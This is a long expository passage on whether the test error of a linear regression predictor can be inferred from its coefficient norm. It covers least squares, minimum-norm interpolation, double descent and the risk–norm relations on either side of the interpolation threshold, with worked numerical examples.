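# Can the Test Error of a Linear Predictor Be Read Off the Norm of Its Coefficients?

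## What would it mean to read a predictor's test error off its norm?

Linear regression predicts a number, the label, from several measured quantities, the features. Each feature has a coefficient, and the prediction is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its coefficient. A statistician estimates the coefficients from training examples, whose labels are known, and then wants to know the test error, which is the average squared error of the predictions on new examples.

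The Euclidean norm of the coefficient vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Anyone who has the fitted model can compute the norm immediately, but measuring the test error takes fresh labelled data, so a reliable way to get the test error from the norm would be useful. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, pose the question in almost these terms. They add that they do not regard the norm as the best measure of a model's capacity, roughly the range of patterns it can fit.

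### The linear model

Take n training examples with d features each. Example i has a feature vector xᵢ and a label

yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ* + εᵢ,

where β* is the true coefficient vector, which nobody observes, and εᵢ is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Stacking the feature vectors as the rows of a matrix X turns the n equations into one: y = Xβ* + ε. The features have mean zero, and the matrix Σ holds their variances and covariances. If every feature has variance 1 and no two features correlate, Σ is the identity matrix and the features are isotropic.

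The prediction x₀ᵀβ̂ for a new example x₀ has two sources of error. The new label contains noise, which adds σ² to the average squared error whatever β̂ is. The fitted coefficients β̂ also differ from the true coefficients β*, which adds the excess risk R, the average of (x₀ᵀβ̂ − x₀ᵀβ*)². This equals the average of (β̂ − β*)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β*). The test error is E = R + σ².

With isotropic features, the excess risk R is the average squared distance between β̂ and β*, and the norm of β̂ is its distance from the origin. The distance from the origin does not in general determine the distance to the unknown β*, so any link between the two has to come from how the fitting procedure chooses β̂.

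I use one example throughout, with d = 500 isotropic features, a true squared norm of 10, and noise variance 1. The number of training examples, n, can vary.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| d | number of features, and so of parameters | 500 |
| n | number of training examples | varies |
| t | sampling ratio, n/d | n/500 |
| Σ | covariance matrix of the features | identity |
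| S | squared length of β* | 10 |
| σ² | noise variance | 1 |
| N | expected squared length of β̂ | 0 if β̂ = 0; 10 if β̂ = β* |
| R | excess risk | 10 if β̂ = 0; 0 if β̂ = β* |
| E | test error, R + σ² | 11 if β̂ = 0; 1 if β̂ = β* |

The entries for β̂ = 0 give a baseline. This predictor ignores the features and has a test error of 11, so a fitted model with a higher test error does worse than ignoring the features.

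Notation varies. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, write γ for d/n, which is 1/t. Wang and colleagues do the same, and their "test risk" is the excess risk R. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, writes γ for n/d and R for the full test error.

### Least squares, ridge regression and the shortest interpolator

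Ordinary least squares picks the vector b that minimises the sum of squared training errors, ‖y − Xb‖². With at least as many examples as features, there is normally one such vector, β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. With fewer examples than features, Xb = y has fewer equations than unknowns, and infinitely many vectors satisfy it exactly. These vectors are called interpolators because they reproduce every training label, noise included. They all have zero training error, so training error can't be used to choose among them.

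The smallest case has one data point and two features. Let the features be (2, 1) and the label 5. Any pair of coefficients with 2b₁ + b₂ = 5 fits perfectly, for instance (0, 5), (1, 3), (2.5, 0) or (2, 1). Their squared lengths are 25, 10, 6.25 and 5. The solutions form a line, and (2, 1) is the point on it nearest the origin, so it is the minimum-norm interpolator. It points in the same direction as the data point. Any component of b at right angles to the data point adds length without changing the fitted label. Mattsson, Zachariah and Stoica, in a lecture note that uses only linear algebra, call the corresponding part of β* unidentifiable, because the training data contain no information about it. Setting it to zero is a common choice. In general the minimum-norm interpolator is β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

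Ridge regression handles the surplus of solutions differently. It minimises ‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖², where the penalty λ > 0 sets the price of length, and the solution is (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. For the single data point this works out as 5/(5 + λ) times (2, 1). At λ = 5 the coefficients are (1, 0.5), and the model predicts 2.5 for a training label of 5. As λ shrinks to zero the ridge solution moves out along the same ray until it reaches (2, 1). The minimum-norm interpolator is the limit of ridge regression, and for that reason many authors call it "ridgeless". (Hastie and colleagues divide the squared training errors by n, so their λ is this one divided by n.)

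Gradient descent, which lowers the training error by small repeated steps, also reaches the minimum-norm interpolator if it starts from zero. Hastie and colleagues prove this by noting that every step adds a combination of the training feature vectors, so the coefficients never gain a component at right angles to all of them, and only the minimum-norm interpolator has no such component. They also explain why this matters to people who work on neural networks. When a very large network's weights barely move during training, the network behaves approximately like a linear model with random features, and gradient descent then finds that model's minimum-norm interpolator.

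### Bias and variance

If the training inputs X are held fixed and the label noise is redrawn many times, the fitted vector changes with each draw. The average of these vectors may differ from β*, and the bias is the excess risk of that average. The variance is the amount that the scatter of the individual fits around their average adds to the excess risk. R is the sum of the bias and the variance.

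In the example with one data point, suppose β* = (1, 3) and σ² = 1. The noiseless label is 5, and the minimum-norm interpolator has mean (2, 1) over the label noise. If the features are isotropic, the bias is the squared distance from (2, 1) to (1, 3), which is 1 + 4 = 5. Label noise ε shifts the fitted vector by (ε/5)(2, 1), which has squared length ε²/5, so the variance is 0.2. The excess risk is therefore 5.2, of which 5 comes from the direction orthogonal to the data point.

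Nakkiran averages over the inputs as well as the noise before splitting the test error into bias and variance. This moves part of the bias into the variance without changing the total, which matters when comparing formulas across papers.

### Double descent

In the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. With too few parameters the model misses real structure (high bias), with too many it fits the noise (high variance), and the best test error lies in between. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve to larger models in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST by least squares on random Fourier features, which are waves of random frequency computed from the pixels, and took the minimum-norm solution whenever several fitted exactly. Test error followed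 the U and then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, as many as there were images, where the model could not classify digits at all. With more features, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. They named this shape double descent, and they call the point where the model first fits all the training labels the interpolation threshold.

The same peak appears if the number of features is fixed and the amount of data grows. Nakkiran simulated isotropic features with d = 1,000, the same kind of set-up as the running example. Test error fell at first, rose to a sharp peak at n = 1,000 and then fell from there on, so over a range of n more data made the predictor worse. A very small ridge penalty does not remove the peak, which is still large at n = d in simulations with a penalty of 10⁻⁵ in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025). Heavier regularisation can hide it, and according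 to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), one should not expect double descent under some ordinary training practices, such as early stopping.

### From the number of coefficients to their size

Doubts about counting parameters are older than double descent. Learning theory in the 1990s suggested that the number of training examples should grow at least in proportion to the number of adjustable weights, yet neural networks often worked with far fewer examples. Bartlett (1998), *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, offered an explanation, and an earlier conference paper, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important...*, gives a short version. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most A for every unit of a network, the probability of misclassifying a new example is at most the share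 of training examples that the network fails to get right by a clear margin, plus a term that depends on A, the depth of the network and the amount of data, but not on the number of hidden units. The theorem concerns classification and sums of absolute values, so it does not carry over directly to squared error and Euclidean length, but it gave researchers a good reason to measure the size of the weights.

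Experiments in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) pointed the same way. In networks with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling as more were added, even with five per cent of the labels scrambled. Something other than the number of weights was limiting what the networks learned. The paper proposed that training implicitly favoured solutions of low complexity, with the norm as a candidate measure.

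The norm looks especially promising for linear models because it peaks where the test error does. Suppose the two-feature example, which has the data point (2, 1) with label 5, gains a second point, (2, 1.1). With β* = (1, 3) the new point's noiseless label is 5.3, but suppose noise raises it to 6.3. The two equations now have a single solution, (−4, 13). Its squared length is 185, against 10 for β*, and its excess risk is 125. The coefficients have to be this large because the two data points are almost parallel, so a gap of 0.1 in one feature must account for a gap of 1.3 in the labels. Data near the threshold are typically like this, as Nakkiran explains, because when n is close to d a new example lies mostly in the span of the earlier ones and has only a small component in a new direction.

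The spike requires both the near-parallel data and the noise. *Double Descent Demystified* (ICLR Blogposts) removed each in turn from ordinary linear regressions on three real datasets and one synthetic one. Deleting the directions in which the training data barely vary shrank or removed the spike, and so did replacing the labels with an exact linear function of the inputs.

Mattsson and colleagues have a neat argument for why the norm climbs towards the threshold. The part of β̂ that comes from noise is the shortest vector v with Xv = ε. Until n reaches d, each new example adds an equation, which can only rule out solutions, so the shortest remaining one never gets shorter. Adding features beyond the threshold lowers the norm, because the fit has more ways to spread the same labels over many small coefficients. Belkin and colleagues saw this on MNIST, where the coefficient norm peaked at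 the same 10,000 features as the test error, and in a toy problem with ten data points, where the norm, suitably scaled, was about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000.

### An equation, a ranking or a bound

Two curves can peak in the same place without determining each other. "Reading the test error off the norm" can mean at least three things.

Reading the test error off the norm can mean having a formula that gives R from N, which is what Wang and colleagues are after. N is an average over random training sets, and a practitioner has only one fit, but for large n and d the squared norm of one fit is usually close to that average. A harder problem is that the formula may also contain S and σ², which are unknown for real data. It could then be exactly true but no help in practice, unless someone can estimate them separately.

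Reading test error off the norm can mean ranking models, so that of two models the one with the smaller norm predicts better. This requires no formula and would be enough for choosing a model. Whether the ranking is right depends on which models are compared. Among the interpolators of the single data point, with β* = (1, 3) and now without noise, the vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (0, 5) have squared lengths 5, 10 and 25 and excess risks 5, 0 and 5, so the shortest predicts no better than the longest. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports a well-known practical case, in which a minimum-norm interpolator on raw MNIST pixels had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. The transform changed the features, so the two norms are lengths in different spaces, but anyone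 who ranks models by norm across different features is making this kind of comparison.

Or it can mean using the norm, the training error and n to compute an upper bound, a number that the test error very probably does not exceed. Bartlett's theorem gives a bound of this type. Such a bound can be correct but uninformative. In the running example, a guarantee that E is below 50 would be true of many predictors but useless, because a predictor that ignores the features already achieves 11. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, warns that bounds of one common kind may be valid but numerically loose for interpolating models.

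The answers differ, and a yes to one version does not settle the others. An exact equation in which R falls as N grows would reverse the ranking. A bound ten times too high might still rank models correctly, and a ranking that is always correct does not give the value of the error.

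## With fewer parameters than data points, does the norm determine the risk?

On average, the norm does determine the risk. When n is at least d + 2 and the inputs are Gaussian, the excess risk of ordinary least squares is an exact linear function of the expected squared norm. But that function depends on S and Σ, and the training errors give a better estimate of the risk without using the norm.

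### The linear law

Substituting y = Xβ* + ε into the least-squares formula gives

β̂ = β* + η, where η = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε.

The error vector η is linear in the label noise, so for fixed inputs it averages to zero. The squared length of the fit is

‖β̂‖² = S + 2β*ᵀη + ‖η‖²,

and the middle term also averages to zero, so N is S plus the average of ‖η‖². With isotropic features that average is also the excess risk, and therefore R = N − S. This much holds for any shape of input distribution, as long as the averages are finite. In the running example, an expected squared norm of 11 means an excess risk of 1.

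Computing either quantity requires the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹, because for fixed X the covariance matrix of η is σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. Suppose the features are Gaussian and isotropic. The reciprocal of the j-th diagonal entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is the residual sum of squares from regressing feature j on the other d − 1 features. This residual sum has a chi-squared distribution, meaning it is distributed as a sum of n − d + 1 squared standard Gaussian variables, so the diagonal entry averages 1/(n − d − 1). The off-diagonal entries average to zero.

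For a general covariance the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1), which Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, use for a three-line proof of the first of these formulas:

R = σ²d/(n − d − 1)

N = S + σ²tr(Σ⁻¹)/(n − d − 1)

Here tr stands for the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The noise and the sample size enter both formulas through the same factor, σ²/(n − d − 1), and eliminating it leaves

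R = d(N − S)/tr(Σ⁻¹).

Wang and colleagues derive the same line using deterministic equivalents. Their formulas for R and N are slightly off in small samples because they have n − d where the exact ones have n − d − 1, but this factor cancels in the relation between R and N, so the line is exact.

### Why the slope is a harmonic mean

The slope of the line is d/tr(Σ⁻¹). This is the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) of the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the variances of the data along its principal directions.

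In a direction where the data have variance v, the noise in the fitted coefficient has variance σ²/(v(n − d − 1)), so the coefficient is estimated less precisely when the data vary less. The noise adds this variance to N and v times this variance to R, because a coefficient error affects predictions less when new inputs vary little in that direction. Every direction therefore adds the same amount, σ²/(n − d − 1), to the risk, while the directions of low variance contribute most of the norm.

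Suppose that in the running example half of the eigenvalues are 1 and half are 0.01, with S still 10. Then tr(Σ⁻¹) is 250 + 25,000 = 25,250, or 50.5 per feature, and the slope is 1/50.5, about 0.02 instead of 1. The ordinary average of the eigenvalues, 0.505, would greatly overestimate the slope. The low-variance half of the directions accounts for 99% of N − S but only half of R.

| n | R, either covariance | N, isotropic | N, half the eigenvalues 0.01 |
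|---|---|---|---|
| 551 | 10.00 | 20.00 | 515 |
| 600 | 5.05 | 15.05 | 265 |
| 750 | 2.01 | 12.01 | 111 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 11.00 | 60.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.33 | 10.33 | 26.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.11 | 10.11 | 15.6 |

A squared norm of about 15 goes with an excess risk of 5 in one column and 0.11 in the other. In the first row, least squares with isotropic features only matches the baseline test error of 11, and it does worse with fewer examples.

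### Changing the units of a feature

A small eigenvalue may result only from the choice of units. In the earlier example with data points (2, 1) and (2, 1.1), the only exact fit was (−4, 13), with squared length 185. If we record the second feature in units a tenth as large, its values become 10 and 11, and the fit becomes (−4, 1.3), with squared length 17.7. A new example that was (1, 1) in the old units is (1, 10) in the new ones, and the prediction is 9 in both cases.

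In every least-squares problem with a unique solution, multiplying a feature by a nonzero c divides its fitted coefficient by c and leaves the predictions unchanged. Mourtada (2019) points out in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* that an invertible linear change of the features also does not change the best worst-case risk that any method can achieve. Rotating the features preserves the norm of the coefficients, but rescaling the features does not. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) note this in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* for a more general measure of sensitivity, which reduces to the squared norm in linear regression.

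The linear law still holds after a change of units because N, S and tr(Σ⁻¹) all change together, but the slope can change greatly. If one of the 500 isotropic features is a length in metres, recording it in kilometres divides its variance by a million and reduces the slope from 1 to about 0.0005, without changing any prediction. We therefore can't infer anything about the risk from the norm without knowing the units of the features.

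### Inputs that are not Gaussian, and features left out

The formula for R relies on Gaussian inputs. In simulations with heavy-tailed inputs and small samples, Sudjianto and Burakov found that it understates the risk. An identity of Mourtada's explains why. The leverage of an example is the rate at which its fitted value changes with its own label, a number between 0 and 1. If ℓ is the leverage of one example in a sample of n + 1, then R is σ² times the average of ℓ/(1 − ℓ). The average of ℓ is always d/(n + 1), but ℓ/(1 − ℓ) rises more steeply as ℓ grows, so uneven leverage raises the risk. Heavy-tailed inputs have uneven leverage because they include occasional extreme examples.

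Equal leverage at every data point would give σ²d/(n − d + 1), and Mourtada proves that no input distribution gives a lower value. For the running example with n = 1,000, this lower bound is 0.998. Gaussian inputs give 1.002, so they are close to the best case.

The linear relation between R and N holds under weaker assumptions than the formula for R. It only requires the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ to be proportional to Σ⁻¹. This holds, for instance, if the features are Σ^(1/2)z, where the entries of z are independent draws from one symmetric distribution. The distribution can be heavy-tailed, as long as the average exists. Outliers then increase R and N − S by the same factor.

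Leaving out relevant features does more damage to the law. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that with Gaussian inputs the omitted part of the signal acts on the fit exactly like extra label noise. Call its variance B. A model with r features then has excess risk

R = B + r(σ² + B)/(n − r − 1).

Suppose we drop 100 of the 500 isotropic features in the running example, where the true coefficients are all of equal size and n = 1,000. The remaining coefficients have true squared norm 8, and B is 2. The expected squared norm of the fitted coefficients falls from 11.0 to 10.0, while the excess risk rises from 1.0 to 4.0. The smaller model follows a line with a different intercept, R = B + N − 8. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (Ullah and Welsh, 2024) reports simulations consistent with this. After 25 of 50 relevant independent features were left out, the median estimates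 of the remaining coefficients over 1,000 trials still matched the true values. Because the omission does not distort the remaining coefficients, their size does not reveal it.

### Using the law on real data

To calculate R from N, we need to know Σ and S. We can estimate Σ from inputs alone, and unlabelled examples are often plentiful. S is harder to estimate because it is the squared length of the vector we are using regression to find. With isotropic features and σ² = 1, an expected squared norm of 11 could mean S = 10 and an excess risk of 1, or S = 1 and an excess risk of 10. The first model has a test error of 2, where ignoring the features would give 11. The second has a test error of 11, where ignoring the features would give 2.

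Estimating S from the same fit is circular. The natural unbiased estimate is ‖β̂‖² − σ̂²tr((XᵀX)⁻¹), where σ̂² is an estimate of the noise variance. Substituting it into the law cancels ‖β̂‖² and leaves an expression in only σ̂² and the inputs.

A better method estimates the risk from the training errors, without using the norm. The formula R = σ²d/(n − d − 1) does not contain S, because η is the same whatever β* is, so the only unknown is σ². Fitting d coefficients absorbs part of the noise, and the sum of squared training errors averages σ²(n − d). Dividing that sum by n − d therefore gives an unbiased σ̂², which *Ridge Regularization* (2020) calls the usual estimate. Multiplying σ̂² by d/(n − d − 1) estimates the excess risk, and adding σ̂² gives the estimated test error. In the running example with n = 1,000, the mean squared training error is about 0.5, so σ̂² is about 1 and the estimated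 test error is about 2.

It does require n > d. An interpolator has no training errors, so estimating its test error takes a different method.

### The norm of a single fit

The law is about averages. In a single fit with isotropic features, the excess risk of that particular β̂ is ‖η‖², and the squared norm exceeds S by

‖η‖² + 2β*ᵀη.

The second term is the cross term that averaged to zero. Its variance for fixed inputs is 4σ²β*ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹β*, and averaging over Gaussian inputs gives 4σ²S/(n − d − 1). The standard deviation is therefore about 2σ√(S/(n − d)).

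In an easy problem with S = 10 and σ² = 1 as before, but only 50 features and n = 1,000, the excess risk averages 50/949, or 0.053. The cross term has a standard deviation of 0.21, four times that average. In roughly two fits out of five, the squared norm is below 10, so the law gives a negative excess risk even when S is known exactly. By contrast, the estimate from the training errors has a standard deviation of about 0.002 if the noise is Gaussian.

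As n grows, the standard deviation of the cross term shrinks roughly as one over the square root of n − d, while the excess risk shrinks as one over n − d. The norm therefore becomes less useful for estimating the excess risk as the model improves. The two quantities are equal when n − d − 1 = σ²d²/(4S), which is at n of about 6,750 in the running example with 500 features. At n = 551 the excess risk is 10 and the cross term has a standard deviation of 0.9, so the norm gives a decent estimate. The excess risk and standard deviation are 1.0 and 0.28 at n = 1,000, and 0.11 and 0.09 at n = 5,000.

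Very close to the threshold, the norm determines the risk, even for a single fit. Sun and colleagues point out that, with isotropic features, the excess risk of any fit differs from its squared norm by at most S + 2√S‖β̂‖. If S = 10 and the squared norm is 10,000, the excess risk is within about 640 of 10,000. If the squared norm is only 11, the bound allows any excess risk up to 42, which is too wide a range to be useful.

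Their simulations used 128 features, S = 1 and noise variance 0.09. Over 128 repetitions with n = 512, the median excess risk was 0.0297 and the median squared norm exceeded S by 0.0299, nearly the same amount, as the law predicts. But by the formula above, the cross term in each fit had a standard deviation of about 0.031, roughly as large as the risk itself, so the agreement appears only because the median is over 128 training sets. Anyone with 128 independent training sets could measure the test error directly by fitting the model on one and testing it on the rest.

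## With more parameters than data points, how is the norm tied to the risk?

When n is below d, the training errors of the minimum-norm interpolator are all zero, but its norm can still be computed. With isotropic features and large n and d, the expected excess risk follows an exact curve as a function of the expected squared norm. This relationship is a straight line when n is above d, but here the risk falls as the norm grows, reaches a minimum and then rises.

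### What the interpolator misses and what it picks up

The interpolator β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y is a combination of the training feature vectors, so it lies in their span. Split the true coefficients β* into a part inside that span, β_in, and a part at right angles to it, β_out. The labels contain no trace of β_out, because Xβ_out = 0. Substituting y = Xβ* + ε gives

β̂ = β_in + η, where η = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε

is the shortest vector that reproduces the label noise. It also lies in the span. Therefore

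‖β̂‖² = ‖β_in‖² + 2β_inᵀη + ‖η‖²

‖β̂ − β*‖² = ‖β_out‖² + ‖η‖².

The second line has no cross term because η and β_out are orthogonal, and the cross term in the first line averages to zero over the noise. So the noise adds the same amount, ‖η‖², to the squared norm and to the excess risk. The signal is divided between them, so the risk includes any part of S that the norm does not.

Hastie and colleagues find the average split by symmetry. Rotating isotropic Gaussian features does not change their distribution, so β* can be turned to lie along any coordinate axis without changing the average of ‖β_in‖². When the d unit coordinate vectors are projected onto the span, the squared lengths of their projections always add up to n, so each averages n/d = t. On average, the span therefore captures a fraction t of the squared length of β*, and β* contributes tS to the norm and (1 − t)S to the risk.

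For fixed inputs, ‖η‖² averages σ²tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹) over the noise. A matrix identity that Zhu and Lu (2026) use in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* makes this trace easy to picture. It equals the sum, over the training examples, of 1/D², where D is the distance of an example's feature vector from the span of all the others. For Gaussian features, the chi-squared argument used for least squares, with n and d exchanged, gives 1/D² an average of 1/(d − n − 1), so the noise contributes σ²n/(d − n − 1). For large n and d this is close to σ²t/(1 − t), and

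N = tS + σ²t/(1 − t)

R = (1 − t)S + σ²t/(1 − t).

Hastie and colleagues prove that both formulas also hold in the limit for non-Gaussian features, if the entries of X are independent draws from one distribution with slightly more than four finite moments. In small samples, the formulas need the correction above. Ullah and Welsh give the exact test error for Gaussian features and show that this error is infinite at n = d − 1 and at n = d. In the running example at n = 450, the exact noise term is 9.18 and the approximation gives 9.

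### The hyperbola

To get a relation between R and N alone, we have to eliminate t. Let

u = (1 − t)S and v = σ²/(1 − t).

The noise term σ²t/(1 − t) is v − σ², so the two formulas become

R + σ² = u + v

N − S + σ² = v − u.

The product uv is Sσ², which does not contain t. Since (u + v)² = (v − u)² + 4uv,

(R + σ²)² = (N − S + σ²)² + 4Sσ².

Wang and colleagues obtain this equation as a special case of a more complicated one for ridge regression, and plot it for the same values as the running example, d = 500, S = 10 and σ² = 1. The left-hand side is the squared test error E², so in the running example

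E² = (N − 9)² + 40.

Plotting E against N gives a hyperbola whose lowest point is at N = S − σ² and E = 2σ√S. With no data, the interpolator is at N = 0 and E = S + σ². The norm always grows with n, so adding examples moves the interpolator along the curve towards larger norms.

| n | N | Missed signal, (1 − t)S | Fitted noise, σ²t/(1 − t) | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
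| 250 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 342 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| 400 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 450 | 18.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 490 | 58.8 | 0.2 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 50.2 |

Up to n = 342, each new example adds more signal than noise to the coefficients, so the risk falls as the norm grows. After that, the noise grows faster and the risk rises with the norm. The missed signal can only shrink from 3.2 to zero, while the fitted noise grows without limit. Close to the threshold, nearly all of the growth in N is noise, which raises R by the same amount, so the curve is almost a straight line of slope 1.

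At n = 450 the interpolator's test error returns to the baseline of 11. Hastie and colleagues show that, in general, the interpolator beats the baseline only if t is below 1 − σ²/S. On the hyperbola this corresponds to a squared norm below 2(S − σ²), or 18 here. If the signal is no stronger than the noise (S ≤ σ²), the hyperbola's lowest point is at a squared norm of zero or less, so only the rising part remains. Every interpolator is then worse than the baseline, and adding data raises the test error further until n passes d.

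### Without noise

If σ² = 0, the hyperbola collapses to

R = S − N.

This is Pythagoras' theorem, because without noise β̂ is β_in, and the squared lengths of β_in and β_out add up to S. So the equation holds for every training set, not only on average, provided the features are isotropic. In the earlier example with the single data point (2, 1) and no noise, the squared norm and the excess risk were both 5, and S was 10.

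With a little noise, such as σ² = 0.01 when S = 10, the risk still falls almost exactly as S − N until the squared norm N is close to 10. The excess risk reaches its minimum of 0.62 at N = 9.99, where n is about 97% of d.

### Two norms for one risk, and two risks for one norm

In the table, the excess risk is 6.0 at squared norms of both 6 and 12. Since E depends on N only through (N − 9)², any two squared norms equally far from 9 have the same risk. At n = 250 the interpolator misses 5 units of signal and fits 1 unit of noise, while at n = 400 it misses 2 and fits 4. We can work out R from N, S and σ², but we can't tell from R = 6 alone which norm the model has.

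Even that requires knowing which side of the threshold the model is on. An expected squared norm of 18 can belong to the interpolator at n = 450, with an excess risk of 10, or to ordinary least squares at n of about 563, where the linear law gives R = N − S = 8. The least-squares norm consists of all 10 units of signal and 8 of noise. The interpolator's norm consists of 9 units of each, and its risk is 2 higher because it includes the missing unit of signal and one more unit of noise.

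In general, the interpolator's risk exceeds that of least squares at equal norm by 2(1 − t)S, where t is the interpolator's sampling ratio. This gap is positive for every t below 1, but it shrinks toward zero as the norm grows, because the line R = N − S is the asymptote of the hyperbola. At N = 58.8, the interpolator's excess risk is 49.2 and the least-squares fit's is 48.8. The comparison applies only to squared norms above S, because least squares with n above d has an expected squared norm greater than S.

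Wang and colleagues instead say in their introduction that, at equal norm, the over-parameterised model consistently has the lower test risk. They support this with experiments on random-feature models, but their own formula for isotropic linear regression contradicts it as a general rule. Their comparison fixes the number of examples and varies the number of features, whereas the running example varies the number of examples.

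### What has to be known besides the norm

The hyperbola depends on S and σ². Anyone who knows both, along with n and d, can calculate R directly and needs the norm only to learn about one particular fit. The norm is more useful when S or σ² is unknown.

Since n and d are always known, there is a simpler relation than the hyperbola. Subtracting the formula for N from the formula for R removes the noise term:

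R = N + (1 − 2t)S.

Calculating the excess risk from the norm requires S but not σ². With exactly half as many examples as features, S isn't needed either, because the expected excess risk equals the expected squared norm. At other ratios, the excess risk can differ widely for the same norm, depending on S. For example, if n = 450, d = 500 and N = 18, the excess risk is 10 when S = 10 and σ² = 1, 18 when S = 0 and σ² = 2 (so the labels are pure noise), and 2 when S = 20 and there is no noise.

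The labels can tell these cases apart. With isotropic features, the average squared label is V = S + σ², which is 11, 2 and 20 in the three cases. Solving this equation and the one for N gives S and σ², and substituting them into E = u + v gives

E = N(2 − t)/t − V.

For N = 18 and t = 0.9, the first term is 22, and the test errors are 11, 20 and 2. So in this model, the norm and the training labels are enough to calculate the test error.

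The calculation still holds if the omitted features are independent of the included ones, because their signal again acts as extra label noise, as Hastie and colleagues show. In the hyperbola for E, S is replaced by the squared length of the included coefficients, and σ² is increased by the omitted signal. With 100 of the 500 features dropped, as before, S becomes 8 and the noise variance becomes 3. The lowest test error that the interpolator can reach as n varies then rises from 6.3 to 9.8. Models with different numbers of features can therefore lie on different hyperbolas.

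All of this requires isotropic features. Otherwise V is no longer S + σ², and noise adds different amounts to the norm and the risk.

### How far one dataset strays from the curve

Hastie and colleagues prove that the risk for given inputs, averaged over the label noise, converges to the formula for R with probability one as n and d grow in proportion. For finite n, they prove that the risk differs from the formula by at most a constant times n^(−1/7) when the inputs have well-behaved tails and n is not close to d. They expect the true difference to be of order n^(−1/2).

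*The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators* (Han and Xu, 2023) describes the whole fitted vector, including the effect of one particular draw of noise. For isotropic features, its equations imply that the interpolator behaves like tβ* plus independent Gaussian errors with equal variance in every coordinate and total variance tE. At n = 250 in the running example, the interpolator halves the true coefficients on average and adds errors with total variance 3.5. The squared norm is then 2.5 + 3.5 = 6, and the excess risk is also 6, as in the table.

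The theorem covers any function of β̂ that changes by no more than the distance β̂ moves. The norm is such a function, and so is the distance from β̂ to β*, which is the square root of the excess risk. With Gaussian features, the probability that such a function differs from its predicted value by ε or more is at most Cd·exp(−dε⁴/C). The theorem does not give the value of C, which depends on how far n/d is from 1, among other things, so it does not provide a margin of error for d = 500. For non-Gaussian features the guarantee is much weaker. The bound on the probability shrinks only as a small power of d, and the result holds for only most true coefficient vectors.

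If the noise is also Gaussian, the standard formulas for Gaussian matrices give margins of error for the running example. At n = 250, the squared norm of a single fit has a standard deviation of about 0.44 around 6.0, and its excess risk has a standard deviation of about 0.34. At n = 450, the standard deviation is about 2.2 around 18.2 for the squared norm and 2.0 around 10.2 for the excess risk. Most of the scatter at n = 450 comes from ‖η‖², which moves the norm and the risk together, so reading a fit's excess risk off the hyperbola at its own norm gives a smaller error, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. A fit with a squared norm of 20 probably has an excess risk near 11.7.

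At n = 250 the norm helps much less. The curve predicts the risk of a single fit to within about 0.3, hardly better than the 0.34 from always predicting the average risk. Much of the scatter there comes from the random position of the span, which has opposite effects on the norm and the risk.

### Rare bad draws

Zhu and Lu study extreme cases, which standard deviations describe poorly. They consider the risk for given inputs, averaged over the noise and the direction of β*. The missed signal is then a fixed number, and only the sum of the 1/D² terms varies between training sets. This sum is very large if one training example lies almost in the span of the others, like the two nearly parallel data points in the earlier example.

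For fixed n and d, they prove that the probability of the noise part exceeding x falls as x^(−k), where k = (|d − n| + 1)/2. In the running example, k is 25.5 at n = 450, so for large x, doubling x divides this probability by about 47 million. At n = 498, k is 1.5, and the noise part has a finite average but infinite variance. At n = 499, k is 1, and the probability falls so slowly that the average is infinite, which agrees with the exact formula of Ullah and Welsh.

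When n and d grow in proportion, the probability that the risk exceeds its typical value by any fixed amount is roughly exp(−½|d/n − 1|·n log n). The rate does not depend on the size of the excess, because a single example close enough to the span of the others can produce any fixed excess. This formula describes the limit, and at d = 500 it gives far too small a probability for moderate excesses. At n = 450 it gives about e^(−153), yet the risk for given inputs has a standard deviation of about 0.34, so an excess of 1 is only about three standard deviations.

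A fixed ridge penalty removes this weakness, because a near-duplicate example can no longer force the coefficients to be large. With Gaussian inputs, the probability of the same excess then shrinks at least as fast as exp(−cn²) for some constant c > 0. Choosing a different interpolator does not help, because every exact fit has the same component inside the span, including all of η. Zhu and Lu prove that the lower bound on the probability of a large risk applies to any method that interpolates.

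In the isotropic model, an unusually large norm indicates such a draw, as it does for least squares very close to the threshold. An interpolator at n = 450 with a squared norm of 100 instead of the usual 18 would have an excess risk of roughly 90, and one could detect this from the coefficients without any test data.

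## How does the covariance of the data change the relation?

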